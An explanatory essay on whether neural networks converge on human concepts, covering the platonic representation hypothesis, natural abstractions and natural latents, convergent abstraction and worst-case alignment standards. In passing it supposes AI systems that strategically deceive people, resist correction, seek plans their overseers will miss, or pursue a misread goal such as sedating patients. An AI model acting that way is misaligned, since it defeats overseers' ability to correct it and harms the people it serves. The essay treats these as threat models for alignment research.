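# Do neural networks converge on human concepts, and does this justify relaxing worst-case demands in AI alignment?

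## What it means for an AI to share our concepts

Neural networks are programs that learn from data. Designers choose an architecture and a training goal, such as predicting the next word of a text, and an automatic procedure then adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers until the network does the task well. If a network ends up with something that works like our concept of a dog, money or harm, it developed during training and wasn't written in by the designers, so researchers have to look for it afterwards.

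Whether an AI comes to share our concepts matters to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, because people use their own concepts to give instructions and judge the results. Researchers have found that separately trained networks often encode the same inputs in similar ways, and that these encodings partly resemble brain activity. Some take this as a sign that advanced AI will use concepts people can recognise, and that alignment methods can rely on its doing so. Others want methods that would work even if it did not.

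### Representations, features and ontologies

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) describes a representation as an internal encoding of data that a model can use to perform some operation. In practice it is a vector, or list of numbers. Each layer of a network turns one list into the next, and the list at a given layer is the network's representation of the input at that layer. In an image classifier, early layers may react to edges, and later ones to parts of objects and larger structures in the scene.

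A tiny network with three neurons in its last layer might turn a photograph of a spaniel into (3, 2, 0), a wolf into (3, 1, 0) and a delivery van into (0, 1, 4). After many more photographs, an observer might notice that the first number is high whenever the picture contains fur, and the third whenever it contains wheels. Fur and wheels are features, which are single properties that the representation encodes. The second number may also track a property, though perhaps not one we have a word for. In this example, each feature corresponds to one neuron. In larger networks, a feature is often a direction, which is a weighted sum of many neurons' values that rises and falls with the property.

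Comparing two networks neuron by neuron is mostly useless, since another network might represent fur with its third neuron and wheels with its first. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) instead compares how networks arrange their inputs. It treats a representation as a function *f* that gives every input a vector, and summarises it by its kernel, *K*(*x*, *y*) = ⟨*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)⟩. The brackets stand for the inner product, which is found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. For the three photographs, spaniel and wolf score 11, spaniel and van score 2, and wolf and van score 1. A second network with the same neurons in another order would produce different vectors but exactly the same three scores, so the two networks agree on how similar the photographs are to one another.

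An ontology is the whole set of concepts a system uses to model the world. These might be atoms, the forces and masses of classical physics, or tables, chairs and people. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* points out that people hold several ontologies at once. We mostly learn another person's ontology by asking, which works only if the person is honest, has a language and already roughly shares our ontology. With a neural network, researchers can at least hope to examine its internals.

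Looking inside a network reveals its representations, but it takes more to establish which concepts they stand for. Landau and Keren illustrate this with a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state switches on when a system sees a dog, and also when it sees a horse in poor light. The state could stand for "dog" and sometimes be mistaken, or it could stand for "dog, or horse in poor light". Landau and Keren argue that kernel comparisons cannot settle which, because they record only which states go along with which inputs. They think settling it requires looking at how the rest of the system uses the state. The puzzle also matters in practice, because the two readings give the same answer on every clear photograph and differ only in poor light.

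### Ontology mismatch and ontological crisis

An AI that manages treatment in a hospital might be instructed to keep patients healthy. Suppose it has learned from years of records to count patients as healthy when their pulse, blood pressure, oxygen and a few dozen laboratory values are all in the normal range. This matches a doctor's judgment for almost every patient. It makes a minor error about an endurance athlete with a resting pulse of 40, and a serious one when it ranks a patient under permanent deep sedation, whose readings are held steady by machines, as the healthiest person on the ward. Ordinary cases would never have exposed the serious error, but a system that searches hard for treatments that score well on its own concept of health may quickly arrive at permanent sedation.

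This is an ontology mismatch: the AI's concepts do not line up with the human concepts that people use to instruct or judge it. The mismatch is mild because any doctor could understand the AI's concept once someone explained it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), consider deeper ones. People might think in terms of rigid bodies and fluids while an AI models the same scene as atoms, an example they find useful but doubt is likely. Or an AI might forecast the course of a society from principles about memes and sociology that never refer to what any individual believes or wants. They worry most about a mess, in which the AI's inner workings are neither higher-level nor lower-level than our concepts, and a person might not recognise them as abstractions at all. They had in mind the large language models of 2021,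 in which researchers could make out some structures but could not make sense of a good deal else.

*The Pointers Problem* gives a reason to doubt that designers could avoid the problem by having people judge outcomes directly. Suppose an AI shows someone pictures of two possible worlds, and in one of them a genocide is taking place in a country the pictures barely show. The viewer will probably rank the two worlds about equally, despite caring a great deal about whether a genocide is happening. People value what happens in the world, whether or not the pictures show it, so a goal that captures their values has to refer to things in somebody's model of the world.

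That dependence on a model causes trouble when the model changes. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes an agent whose programmers understand its ontology and wrote its goal in those terms. The goal might be to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then replaces classical physics with quantum physics, where atoms are no longer basic and its model may not refer to them at all. The goal no longer has a clear meaning, and the agent has to restate it in the new ontology before it can plan. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis. It is a bigger change than learning a new fact. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* contrasts coming to believe that a particular dog, Fido, exists with ceasing to believe that dogs exist. The hospital AI would face a crisis if it came to model its wards as populations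 of human and bacterial cells, with no patients.

De Blanc proposed a way to translate an agent's goal from its old ontology, *O*₀, to its new one, *O*₁. The goal is a utility function *U* that assigns a number to each state of *O*₀. To use it in *O*₁, the agent needs a map φ from each state of *O*₁ to a state of *O*₀, or to a probability distribution over several. It can then score a new state by translating it back and applying *U*. De Blanc looked for the φ that, together with a companion map in the opposite direction, makes the two models as nearly interchangeable as possible. Translating a state from one model into the other, predicting there what an action will do, and translating the result back should give close to what the first model predicts on its own. The two models should also agree on what the agent's sensors will report. A search program adjusts both maps to make the total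 disagreement as small as it can.

In the test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can sense only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between, and it wants to be at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best of ten runs matched left end to left end and right end to right end, and split the new middle cell about evenly between the two old inner ones. The translated goal assigns full value to the right-hand cell and none to the others, as it intuitively should.

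De Blanc acknowledged that this success is small, since the method is ad hoc and not computationally tractable for large ontologies. It also works here because a five-cell corridor is very similar to a four-cell one. De Blanc argued that we should expect such similarity in general, because two models of the same reality should each resemble that reality and therefore each other. The argument takes up one sentence of the paper, but the debate about convergence is in effect about how far it holds.

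### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"AI will share our concepts" can mean that networks share concepts with one another, that networks share concepts with people, or that an AI's goals are stated in those shared concepts. The first can be true without the second. In the hospital example, ten networks trained separately on the same records could all learn to equate health with normal readings, a concept no doctor would agree with.

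The AI may well need the doctor's concept of health too, if part of its job is to predict what doctors will write in their notes. It would then share our concept in a real sense, but the normal-readings score could still determine its treatment decisions. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* likewise grants that training on vast amounts of human writing plausibly gives AI systems quite human-like representations of helpfulness or honesty, and that a system can know what such words mean without being motivated by them.

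Studies of convergence bear on the first two claims. Comparing the kernels of two networks tests whether they arrange inputs alike. Comparing a network with brain recordings, or with people's judgements of what looks similar, tests whether it arranges inputs as we do. Huh and colleagues review both kinds of study. Neither comparison measures what a system is trying to bring about. Fodor's puzzle also means that, even for the first two claims, a match in arrangement is weaker evidence than a match in meaning.

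The first two claims still matter to anyone who cares mainly about the third. *Convergence of abstractions* describes the hope that, if a system's world model represents human values accurately enough, designers could build a comparatively simple optimiser around the model and point it at that representation. The same text calls this plan far from sufficient, but the plan cannot work at all if the world model lacks such a representation.

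### Typical-case and worst-case standards

How much convergence would help also depends on what one demands of an alignment method. Suppose developers have a technique for finding the doctor's concept of health inside the hospital AI and tying the AI's goal to it. They train a hundred networks, varying the random starting numbers and the order of the data, and the technique works on 97. The technique meets the typical-case standard, which requires a method to work for the systems that training usually produces. Because of the three failures, it does not meet the worst-case standard, which requires a method to work for every system that training could plausibly produce. Even if it had worked on all hundred, it would fail the worst-case standard if someone could convincingly describe a failure that nobody has observed.

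Paul Christiano set out the stricter standard in *My research methodology*. He observes that most techniques for avoiding badly misaligned AI depend on what neural networks happen to learn and how they generalise. He wants algorithms for which nobody can tell a plausible story of how they lead to an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. Christiano and colleagues apply the same rule in their ARC report: if a system might happen to reason in a certain way, however unlikely, "our training strategy is not allowed to fail". They do not claim that the bad cases are common, and ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* allows that they may or may not come up in practice.

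The word "plausibly" limits which failure stories count. Christiano rejects a story in which an AI predicts the world by simulating it at the level of atoms, because the computer running the simulation would have to be part of what it simulates. He keeps a milder version, in which the AI's model is lower-level or stranger than ours. He is also willing to add an assumption about the world and discard the stories that violate it. So evidence about what networks learn can count even under the worst-case standard, provided it is strong enough to make some alien ontologies implausible and not just uncommon.

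Both standards concern which systems training produces, not how one system behaves on rare inputs. The hospital AI could be the kind that every training run produces and still go wrong with the sedated patient. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* explains why the difference matters. Training does not search for dangerous networks, so the chance of getting one depends on how common they are. If half the networks it might find were safe, the chance of getting a safe one would be 50%. But a misaligned AI choosing among plans searches for the ones its overseers will miss, and a single such plan may be enough.

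Researchers hold roughly three positions. John Wentworth, in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, and Huh and colleagues, with their platonic representation hypothesis, expect capable learners to arrive at much the same concepts because the world favours them. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay of May 2026, accepts that learners often converge, but holds that they do so under shared conditions and can diverge when the architecture, training or strength of optimisation changes. Christiano and colleagues want alignment methods that work whatever concepts an AI has, so they think researchers must solve ontology identification, the task of finding which parts of the AI's world model correspond to ours.

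## The case that capable learners arrive at the same concepts

Most researchers who expect advanced AI to share our concepts argue that the world has its own structure, and that anything that learns to predict the world well must learn that structure, however different its internals are from ours. Some of the early evidence came from studies of individual neurons in neural networks.

### The same features in different networks

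In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined an image classifier called InceptionV1 and found curve detectors, neurons that respond to a curved edge at a particular angle. These come in families that together cover every angle. Each curve detector takes input from cruder curve detectors in an earlier layer, with strong positive weights arranged along the shape of the curve, while detectors for the opposite angle suppress it. Olah and colleagues call a set of features and the weights that connect them a circuit. They understood the curve circuit well enough to set all its weights by hand, and the handmade version behaved much like the original.

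"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" proposed universality, the claim that similar features and circuits form across different networks and tasks. Curve detectors had appeared in four classifiers with different architectures. A couple of low-level features had also appeared in networks trained on photographs of places rather than the usual objects.

Curve detectors were predictable in a vision system, and animal brains were already known to have them. High-low frequency detectors are less obvious. They respond to fine detail on one side of an image patch and smooth, blurry texture on the other, which probably helps the network find the edge of an object against an out-of-focus background. *Zoom In* shows them in the same four classifiers, and *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports fifteen in one early layer of InceptionV1. An unexpected feature is better evidence of universality than an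 expected one, because researchers are less likely to have read it into the data.

Olah and colleagues still called their evidence anecdotal. Neurons in two networks can fire on nearly the same photographs yet detect different things, such as fur and dog bodies. They wanted someone to characterise several features in detail, then show that the same features form in many models and that the same weights connect them. They said it would be extremely strong evidence if researchers found a feature first in artificial networks and only later in a brain. Some neuroscientists had suggested to them that high-low frequency detectors might be such a feature.

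A finding reported in March 2026 may be an example of this convergence. Scientific Frontline's *How mice see* (2026) describes a new class of neurons in the mouse's primary visual cortex. Each has a receptive field (the region of the scene it responds to) with two parts that respond differently to coarse and fine patterns. The team trained networks to imitate individual mouse neurons, used them to predict which images would excite each neuron most, and showed those images to real mice. The Stanford-led experiments confirmed the predictions, according to AZoLifeSciences' *Newly Discovered Neurons Respond to Complex Spatial Frequencies* (2026). The imitation networks had learned from mouse recordings, so their success is weak evidence for universality. The stronger evidence is that the neurons resemble detectors that had formed years earlier in classifiers with no access to brain data. If the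 resemblance holds up in detail, mice and classifiers have independently arrived at the same low-level visual feature, though such a feature is far simpler than a concept like harm.

### Why training might push networks together

Huh and colleagues propose a broader hypothesis, the platonic representation hypothesis, that networks with different data and training goals are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows on a wall. Photographs and sentences are like those shadows, and the hypothesis is that networks recover more and more of the reality that produced them. They suggest three pressures that could cause this convergence.

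One pressure toward shared concepts is the number of tasks a network has to perform. A network that only has to separate animals from vehicles could rely on fur, wheels, or perhaps a road in the background. If it also has to name the breed, judge how far away the animal is and describe the scene in words, far fewer representations will work. More data has a similar effect, since every example adds a constraint. Huh and colleagues count predicting text as many tasks at once, which would make this pressure especially strong for large language models.

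Greater model capacity is another reason networks might converge. Suppose there is a best representation for some training goal. Two small networks may be unable to express it and may settle on different approximations. Two larger networks can both get closer to it, and so closer to each other.

But extra capacity could equally make networks less alike. A network with a billion parameters has many more ways to fit the same data than one with a million, and most of them are needlessly complicated. Huh and colleagues therefore argue that deep networks tend to find simple fits, and that this simplicity bias may grow stronger with size. Some of the bias comes from deliberate penalties such as weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero during training, but some appears even without a penalty.

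These are hypotheses about training, and they depend on one another. The capacity argument works only if there is a best representation to converge on. Training on many tasks makes it more plausible that only a few good representations exist, and simplicity is supposed to select among them. Huh and colleagues therefore restrict their claim to systems that perform well on many tasks. A system that only predicts protein structures, or only keeps a car in its lane, may do best with shortcuts that have little to do with the wider world. By the same reasoning, the hospital AI from the previous section would have more use for a doctor's concept of health if it also had to forecast relapses and answer questions from patients' families.

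### From nearby events to a shared kernel

This leaves open which representation networks would converge on. Huh and colleagues propose a candidate and derive it for an idealised world.

In this model, the world is a sequence of separate events, *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on. A learner has access only to observations of them, such as a picture *x* or a sentence *y* for each event. The crucial assumption is that observation is deterministic and one-to-one, meaning that every event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and no two events produce the same picture or the same sentence.

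The learner is contrastive, meaning that it learns by telling two kinds of pairs apart. Real pairs consist of two observations that occurred close together in time. Fake pairs consist of two observations drawn independently. Write *P*(*a*, *b*) for the probability that a real pair consists of *a* and *b*, and *P*(*a*) for how often *a* turns up overall. A fake pair then consists of *a* and *b* with probability *P*(*a*)*P*(*b*). If real and fake pairs are equally common, the odds that a given pair is real are

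*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*)*P*(*b*)).

The learner has to express its guess through the inner product of the two vectors it assigns, which is the kernel from the previous section. Training pushes the inner product towards the logarithm of these odds, up to an offset *c*:

⟨*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)⟩ = log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*)*P*(*b*))] + *c*.

The logarithm on the right is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI, of *a* and *b*. It is positive when they occur together more often than chance would predict, zero when they are independent and negative when they occur together less often. The offset has to be the same for every pair, because swapping *a* and *b* changes neither the inner product nor the PMI. Reaching this solution exactly requires enough data, successful optimisation and a world that meets a mild smoothness condition.

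Say that dogs make up 10% of events and leads 5%. Chance alone would put a dog and then a lead in 0.5% of pairs. If 4% of real pairs are like this, the ratio is 8, and the PMI is 3 when the logarithm has base 2. Now the one-to-one assumption comes in. Pictures of dogs turn up near pictures of leads exactly as often as dogs turn up near leads, and the same is true of sentences about them. So a network that has only ever seen pictures and a network that has only ever read sentences both arrive at 3, plus an offset. In general,

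⟨*f*ₓ(*x*ₐ), *f*ₓ(*x*ᵦ)⟩ − *c*ₓ = PMI(*z*ₐ, *z*ᵦ) = ⟨*g*(*y*ₐ), *g*(*y*ᵦ)⟩ − *c*′,

where *f*ₓ is the picture network's representation and *g* the sentence network's. The two have the same kernel, up to an offset, and the statistics of events fix what it is.

Real observations rarely correspond one-to-one with events. Suppose the sentences use the single word "cord" for both leads and ropes, that ropes also make up 5% of events, and that they occur near dogs only as often as chance predicts. The picture network learns a ratio of 8 for leads and 1 for ropes, while the sentence network learns 4.5 for cords and cannot distinguish the two. Huh and colleagues concede that the exact argument fails in such cases. Some information may also be available in only one medium. No picture plainly conveys a belief in freedom of speech, and words may never capture what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse.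 They suggest a weaker version, in which two networks agree only up to a limit set by the information their inputs share and by each network's capacity. As a first test, they had a language model condense detailed image captions to various lengths. The more detail a caption kept, the better its representation in language models matched the image's representation in vision models, as the weaker version predicts.

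### The colour study

Huh and colleagues used colour to test whether something similar happens with real data. They sampled 300,000 pairs of pixels, at most four pixels apart, from a collection of small photographs and counted how often each pair of colours occurred near each other. From these counts they calculated the PMI of every pair of colours, then arranged the colours in a three-dimensional space, placing those with a high PMI close together.

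For language, they put each of 20 colour words into three plain sentences, such as "This color is" followed by the word. They fed the sentences to two language models, one trained contrastively and one trained to predict missing words, and arranged the colour words by the distances between the resulting vectors. Both layouts were roughly like the one from pixels, and all three resembled CIELAB, a standard colour space in which equal distances are meant to look like equal differences to the human eye.

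The pixel result is the stronger evidence, because the procedure used no labels and no information about which colours look alike. But the study is small, and Huh and colleagues rotated, scaled and if necessary flipped each layout to fit CIELAB as well as possible. They show the match in pictures and give no numerical measure of it. Colour is also a favourable case, since nearby patches of the same object tend to have similar colours.

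"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" lists other limits on its claim. Robotics had not shown the same convergence, partly because slow, expensive hardware makes training data scarce. Some of the convergence may come from developers' choices, since they often try to build systems that reason like people and favour designs that run well on existing chips. The measured agreement between vision and language models was also only 0.16 on a scale that runs to 1.

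### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Huh and colleagues start from what networks learn, while Wentworth starts from the physical world and asks what a learner could find in it. A gear contains more atoms than anyone could track, but almost all that matters to the rest of the machine is the gear's angle and how fast it turns. The jostling of individual atoms has no effect that anyone could predict a metre away. To predict the machine with limited memory, a learner does well to store the gear's angle and speed and ignore its individual atoms.

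The natural abstraction hypothesis generalises from such cases. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* splits it into three claims. The first, abstractability, is that for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system contains all the information about it that is relevant far away. The second, human-compatibility, is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. The third, convergence, is that a wide variety of learners will come to use approximately the same summaries. Someone could accept abstractability, which much of science depends on, and still doubt that our ideas of justice or friendship are summaries of this kind.

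The hypothesis allows minds to differ in which natural concepts they use. In the discussion that follows *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth gives the example of a prehistoric tribe near the equator that never encounters snow and so never uses the concept. Under the hypothesis, natural concepts are roughly discrete, with gaps between them. Some people may distinguish more kinds of snow than others, but no two people's intuitive notions of snow differ by an arbitrarily small amount. Wentworth thinks this explains how we learn words. A child who hears "dog" a few times works out what it means, though the examples fit countless other categories, such as dogs plus horses in poor light. If there are only a few natural candidates, a few examples are enough to choose between them. Similarly, instructions that pointed an AI roughly at the right concept would be enough to pick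 it out, because no other natural concept would be close to it.

Commenters there were less sure that one environment yields one set of concepts. One described traditional Polynesian navigators, who track their progress by imagining a third island and its position against the stars. Western anthropologists mistook this island for an emergency refuge, and the navigators had as much trouble with Western maps. Another commenter proposed separating a weaker hypothesis, that the world offers a manageable number of useful concepts, from a stronger one, that there is a single natural set for everyone. The navigators are a problem mainly for the stronger version, since both ways of describing a voyage work and outsiders eventually learned what the third island was for. But even if the weaker version is true, an AI might use useful concepts that we do not, and someone would have to check which of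 its concepts correspond to ours.

### Natural latents

The hypothesis needs a precise account of what makes a summary natural. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) give one in *Natural Latents* and use it to prove conditions under which one reasoner's concept must be recoverable from another's.

Imagine two ideal reasoners, Alice and Bob, who observe the same two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂. They make identical predictions about these parts. To explain what they observe, each also posits latent variables, quantities that nobody observes directly, and here they may differ completely. Call a latent variable Λ. It is natural if it meets two conditions. The first, mediation, is

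*P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) · *P*(*X*₂ | Λ).

In words, once you know Λ, learning about *X*₁ tells you nothing more about *X*₂. Whatever connects the two parts goes through Λ. The other condition is redundancy:

Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂.

Each part alone is enough to work out Λ. In practice this holds only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell allow a small error ε and require *H*(Λ | *X*₁) ≤ ε and *H*(Λ | *X*₂) ≤ ε. The entropy *H* measures, in bits, the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing one part. For example, you can measure the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in any sizeable chunk of it, and once you know the temperature, the details of one chunk give you almost no further information about a distant one.

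A biased coin illustrates the conditions. Suppose it lands heads 70% of the time, and let *X*₁ be the first 500 flips and *X*₂ the next 500. If the first half gives 352 heads and the second 343, the estimated biases are 0.704 and 0.686. Redundancy holds approximately because either half alone is enough to estimate the bias, with a typical error of about 0.02. Mediation holds exactly because the first half doesn't help predict the second once the bias is known. Someone who doesn't know the bias will raise their forecast for the second half from 250 heads to about 350 after seeing the first, while someone who knows it expects 350 whatever the first half shows.

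The coin is a good example only when each part is a large batch of flips, because a single flip gives very little information about the bias. Even a large batch gives only an estimate. Rounding the bias to the nearest tenth makes it easier to recover from either half of the flips, except when the bias is near the boundary between two rounded values. But the rounded figure leaves out a little information that the halves share. Natural latents in the real world will usually involve a similar compromise.

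Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure of recovering her latent from Bob's if and only if hers is natural. Bob's latent must also satisfy mediation, but it need not be natural. If Alice's latent is natural, she can work it out from *X*₁ alone or from *X*₂ alone, so it is information that the two parts share. Bob's latent mediates between the parts, so it must contain everything they share, including Alice's latent. Conversely, Bob could use *X*₁ itself as his latent, since it trivially mediates. If Alice can recover her latent even then, it must be a function of *X*₁. By the same argument, it must also be a function of *X*₂, which gives redundancy.

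In the coin example, Bob might think in terms of the coin's shape and weight distribution, or he might just memorise the first 500 flips. Alice can recover the approximate bias in either case. But suppose her concept were the bias together with the result of the first flip. This concept would still mediate between the halves, but the first flip can't be recovered from the second half, and Bob couldn't reconstruct it if he tracked only the bias.

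The theorem's conclusion also holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met. In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, someone flips a coin 1,000 times, records whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats the process with the same coin. If every bias was equally likely to begin with, the second batch of flips leaves on average only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result, compared with 1 bit for the toss of a fair coin. The theorem then implies that knowing the coin's bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that result.

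In the alignment case, Alice is a person and Bob is an AI. If the person's concept is a natural latent, the AI's model contains the information needed to recover it, however strange the AI's own concepts are. This result is stronger than finding that most networks agree, because it covers every model that meets the assumptions. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* accordingly lists the worst case as the target of this line of research, and estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers work on it.

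### What the theorem presupposes

The theorem guarantees its result only for models that meet its assumptions. The person and the AI must make the same predictions about *X*₁ and *X*₂, and the AI's latent must account for everything that connects *X*₁ and *X*₂. An AI that predicts much better than we do violates the first assumption, at least where it is better. The theorem can still apply to parts of the world where the AI's predictions match ours.

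Learners also have to agree on how to divide the world into parts, and the division can determine whether a concept is natural at all. For example, suppose two particles are always both in the left half of a room or both in the right half, but their positions within that half are independent. You can tell the side from either particle's position, and once you know the side, one position does not help you predict the other, so the side is a natural latent. If you instead describe the particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them, you can tell the side from the centre of mass but not from the distance, so the side is no longer a natural latent. Physics arguably favours some divisions over others, since influences travel through space and separate regions make natural parts. But physicists use centres of mass all the time, and nobody has shown that every sensible learner would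 settle on the same division.

"Recoverable" in the theorem means only that the information is present, and it may still be hard to extract. The product of two large prime numbers determines both primes, but working them out may take impractically long. An AI's model could determine our concept of health in the same way. Optimists need the translation to be reasonably short and easy to find, and the theorem does not show that it is.

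Not every pair of parts has a natural latent. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be determined with certainty from either part alone, and the parts are independent once that quantity is known. An infection may explain why a fever and a raised white-cell count occur together, but neither sign alone reliably reveals the infection, so it fails the first condition, redundancy. It might come closer to meeting that condition if each part were a full day of the patient's records. Experiments are needed to show how many human concepts meet both conditions, and over which parts of the world.

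The theorem also leaves open whether a learner will use a natural latent as one of its own concepts, but Wentworth and Lorell give an intuitive argument that it often will. A natural latent is the smallest summary that accounts for what two parts have in common, which should suit a learner with limited capacity. It is also the largest summary that can be recovered from either part alone, which should suit a learner that must work with missing or unreliable inputs.

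### What optimists infer for alignment

*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* argues that alignment becomes dramatically simpler if the hypothesis is true, because many different architectures would reliably learn the things that human values are about. Developers of the hospital AI could look for its concept of a patient, expect to find something close to ours, and use it both to check the AI's plans and to state its goal.

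Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, considers the opposite case, in which people build superhuman AI agents that pursue goals, and human concepts have no faithful translation into the agents' own. Wentworth takes this to be roughly what the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky expects. An AI could not then hold our values, or even follow our instructions as we mean them. An AI that cared about keeping humans around would care about its own version of "humans", and might replace us with something that matches that version but takes fewer resources. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks, would find only rough correlations that break down in new situations. Corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept correction, might survive if it happened to be a natural enough concept to carry over. Wentworth calls this version oversimplified, and thinks the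 more realistic worry is that a translation exists but is very long, so that developers would need great precision to instil it. Even so, Wentworth considers a 99% probability of doom reasonable in a world where natural abstraction basically fails.

If capable learners do largely arrive at the same concepts, most human concepts have a reasonably short translation into the AI's concepts. That makes the technical approaches to alignment possible again, but it doesn't solve alignment. In the discussion of the essay, Wentworth does not expect ordinary training to reliably point an AI at a goal its builders chose. He puts more hope in methods that would find a concept inside the AI and direct its search for plans towards that concept.

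Wentworth, one of the hypothesis's main proponents, gives Yudkowsky's view on this point a probability of about 10 to 20%. Combined with the 99% figure, this implies a roughly 10 to 20% chance of catastrophe from the failure of shared concepts alone, if such agents are built.

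## The case that convergence depends on shared conditions

Today's neural networks have similar designs and training goals, and they learn from similar data, much of it from the internet. These similarities might explain why networks agree, though optimists think they agree because the world favours certain concepts. If the similarities are the cause, the agreement is real and useful while they last, but it may break down in an AI built or trained differently. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher at Charles University in Prague, defends a similar view in *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*.

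### Sharks, dolphins and squid

Sharks, dolphins and the extinct marine reptiles ichthyosaurs have much the same body shape, though their ancestors looked very different. All of them needed to swim fast without wasting energy, and the same shape works well for a fish, a mammal or a reptile. Biologists call this convergent evolution.

Squid and octopuses also hunt in the sea, but they have no spine and look nothing like sharks. The shark's shape is convergent among animals with spines, but it depends on having a spine, which evolved only once. Kulveit calls this kind of dependence contingency, a term from biology.

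Kulveit applies both ideas to concepts because training changes a network somewhat as natural selection changes a species. Learners should converge when they have similar data, face similar pressures, try to do similar things and have a limited range of workable solutions. One of the strongest pressures is to save storage and computation, since all physical computation uses resources. An atom-by-atom description of an apple has about 10²⁵ degrees of freedom (quantities that can vary), but a handful of variables, such as its position and momentum, are often enough. Arithmetic also saves effort, because a learner that knows 3 + 2 = 5 does not have to learn it separately for sheep and coins. Kulveit therefore expects animals, people, vision networks and even video-compression software to represent the world as containing objects.

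Wentworth could accept all of this. The disagreement is about how many of our other concepts depend on something like a spine. A network's architecture could play that role. Kulveit cites image classifiers whose mistakes became much more human-like once they had to give consistent answers at several resolutions. Higher-level concepts probably also depend on lower-level ones. For example, an AI that did not divide the world into bodies might never form the concept of a patient.

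### Four levels of shared environment

Kulveit distinguishes four levels at which learners can share an environment. Every learner in our universe shares its physics. Some also share the scale at which people mostly think, around a metre, a second and a kilogram. Some share our senses, while an animal that relies on sonar or smell will learn different abstractions. Systems that learn from human data share our language and culture.

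Kulveit imagines aliens landing on Earth to show what each level adds. They share our physics, so they should have concepts of arithmetic, geometry, causes and approximate objects. If they also live at our scale and in similar surroundings, they should have categories like liquid, container, tool, obstacle and perhaps market. Kulveit would expect them to share concepts like chair, money and promise if they studied Earth or trained on human data.

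The hospital AI shares our physics and deals with things at our scale, but its senses are monitors and laboratory tests. If it also learns from doctors' notes, it shares part of the doctors' linguistic world. Without the notes it would probably still learn something like blood pressure, but it would have much less reason to learn what a doctor means by health.

On this view, whether an AI shares our concepts depends partly on how people train it. Kulveit worries about heavier use of reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for its results, and about strong optimisation, which could exploit small differences between an AI's concepts and ours. An AI's concept of an apple, or of goodness, might match ours in almost every ordinary case but stop matching once the AI relied on it heavily. Kulveit does not know whether current systems have learned such fragile concepts or more robust ones,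 and the two would look the same in ordinary cases.

### What agreement reveals about the world

Kulveit separates two parts of the natural abstraction hypothesis, abstractability and convergence, because evidence that learners converge does not show that the summaries they share come from the world. Similar learners under similar pressures might agree on a concept that reflects their own similarities more than the world. Kulveit accepts that natural latents are one important source of convergence, but points out that this leaves open whether a learner would keep the same concepts if its architecture or training goal changed.

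The cause of the agreement affects what researchers can learn about the world from networks. *The Plan*, a 2025 update on the natural abstraction programme, proposes working out how networks encode patterns in their data, then looking inside them to learn about natural abstractions in the world. If shared design causes part of the agreement, some of what researchers find this way will be facts about the networks rather than the world.

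*Lessons from Convergent Evolution for AI Alignment*, an earlier essay on the same analogy, is more hopeful. It describes imaginary scientists from another universe who have simplified 3D models of our animals and some evolutionary history, but know nothing of our physics. The essay's guess is that they could work out a decent amount of our physics from cases of convergence. This seems plausible, but only if their collection includes swimmers without spines, such as squid. If every swimmer had a spine, they could not tell which parts of its shape were due to the water and which to the spine. In the same way, agreement between networks is better evidence about the world when the networks have less in common.

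A commenter on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* doubted that the two views differ as much as Kulveit suggests. The commenter thought the pressures that matter are nearly universal, because every learner benefits from predicting well and using little time and memory. If learners had to share more than this to converge, the natural abstraction hypothesis would be too weak to be worth having. The commenter also expected learners with different senses to share many concepts but have some of their own.

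But universal pressures can still lead to different concepts when learners have to predict different things. Suppose two hospital systems can each store a single yes-or-no fact about every patient. One has to predict whether the patient's blood pressure will drop in the next hour, and the other whether the patient will be living at home in a year. Both need to predict well and store little, but they will probably store different facts. A system with more memory that had to predict both outcomes would store both facts. The commenter's objection is therefore strongest for general-purpose learners that have to predict much the same things, and weakest for specialised ones.

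Other commenters disagreed about whether similarity is objective. If a concept is a cluster of similar things, the concept depends on how one measures similarity. Colours that cluster tightly when described by their amounts of red, green and blue often don't when described by hue, saturation and lightness. One commenter concluded that natural concepts require a natural measure of similarity, which nobody has established.

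A defender of natural abstractions replied that information theory does not depend on such a measure. The defender drew random dots from two bell-shaped clouds, then smoothly stretched and bent the picture until no clusters were visible. The shortest description of the dots was still that each came from one of two sources, and one could guess each dot's source fairly well. This is a good answer when a new description changes each dot separately, but it does not cover descriptions that mix the parts of a system together. For example, the centre-of-mass description of two particles can destroy a natural latent.

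### Data from human instruments

Nearly all the data that networks learn from come through human instruments. Most cameras record roughly the light that people can see, and microphones mostly record sounds that people can hear. People then choose what to photograph, write down and keep. A vision network and a language model may agree about cars partly because the same people photograph cars and write about them, in which case the agreement is evidence about human interests as well as about cars.

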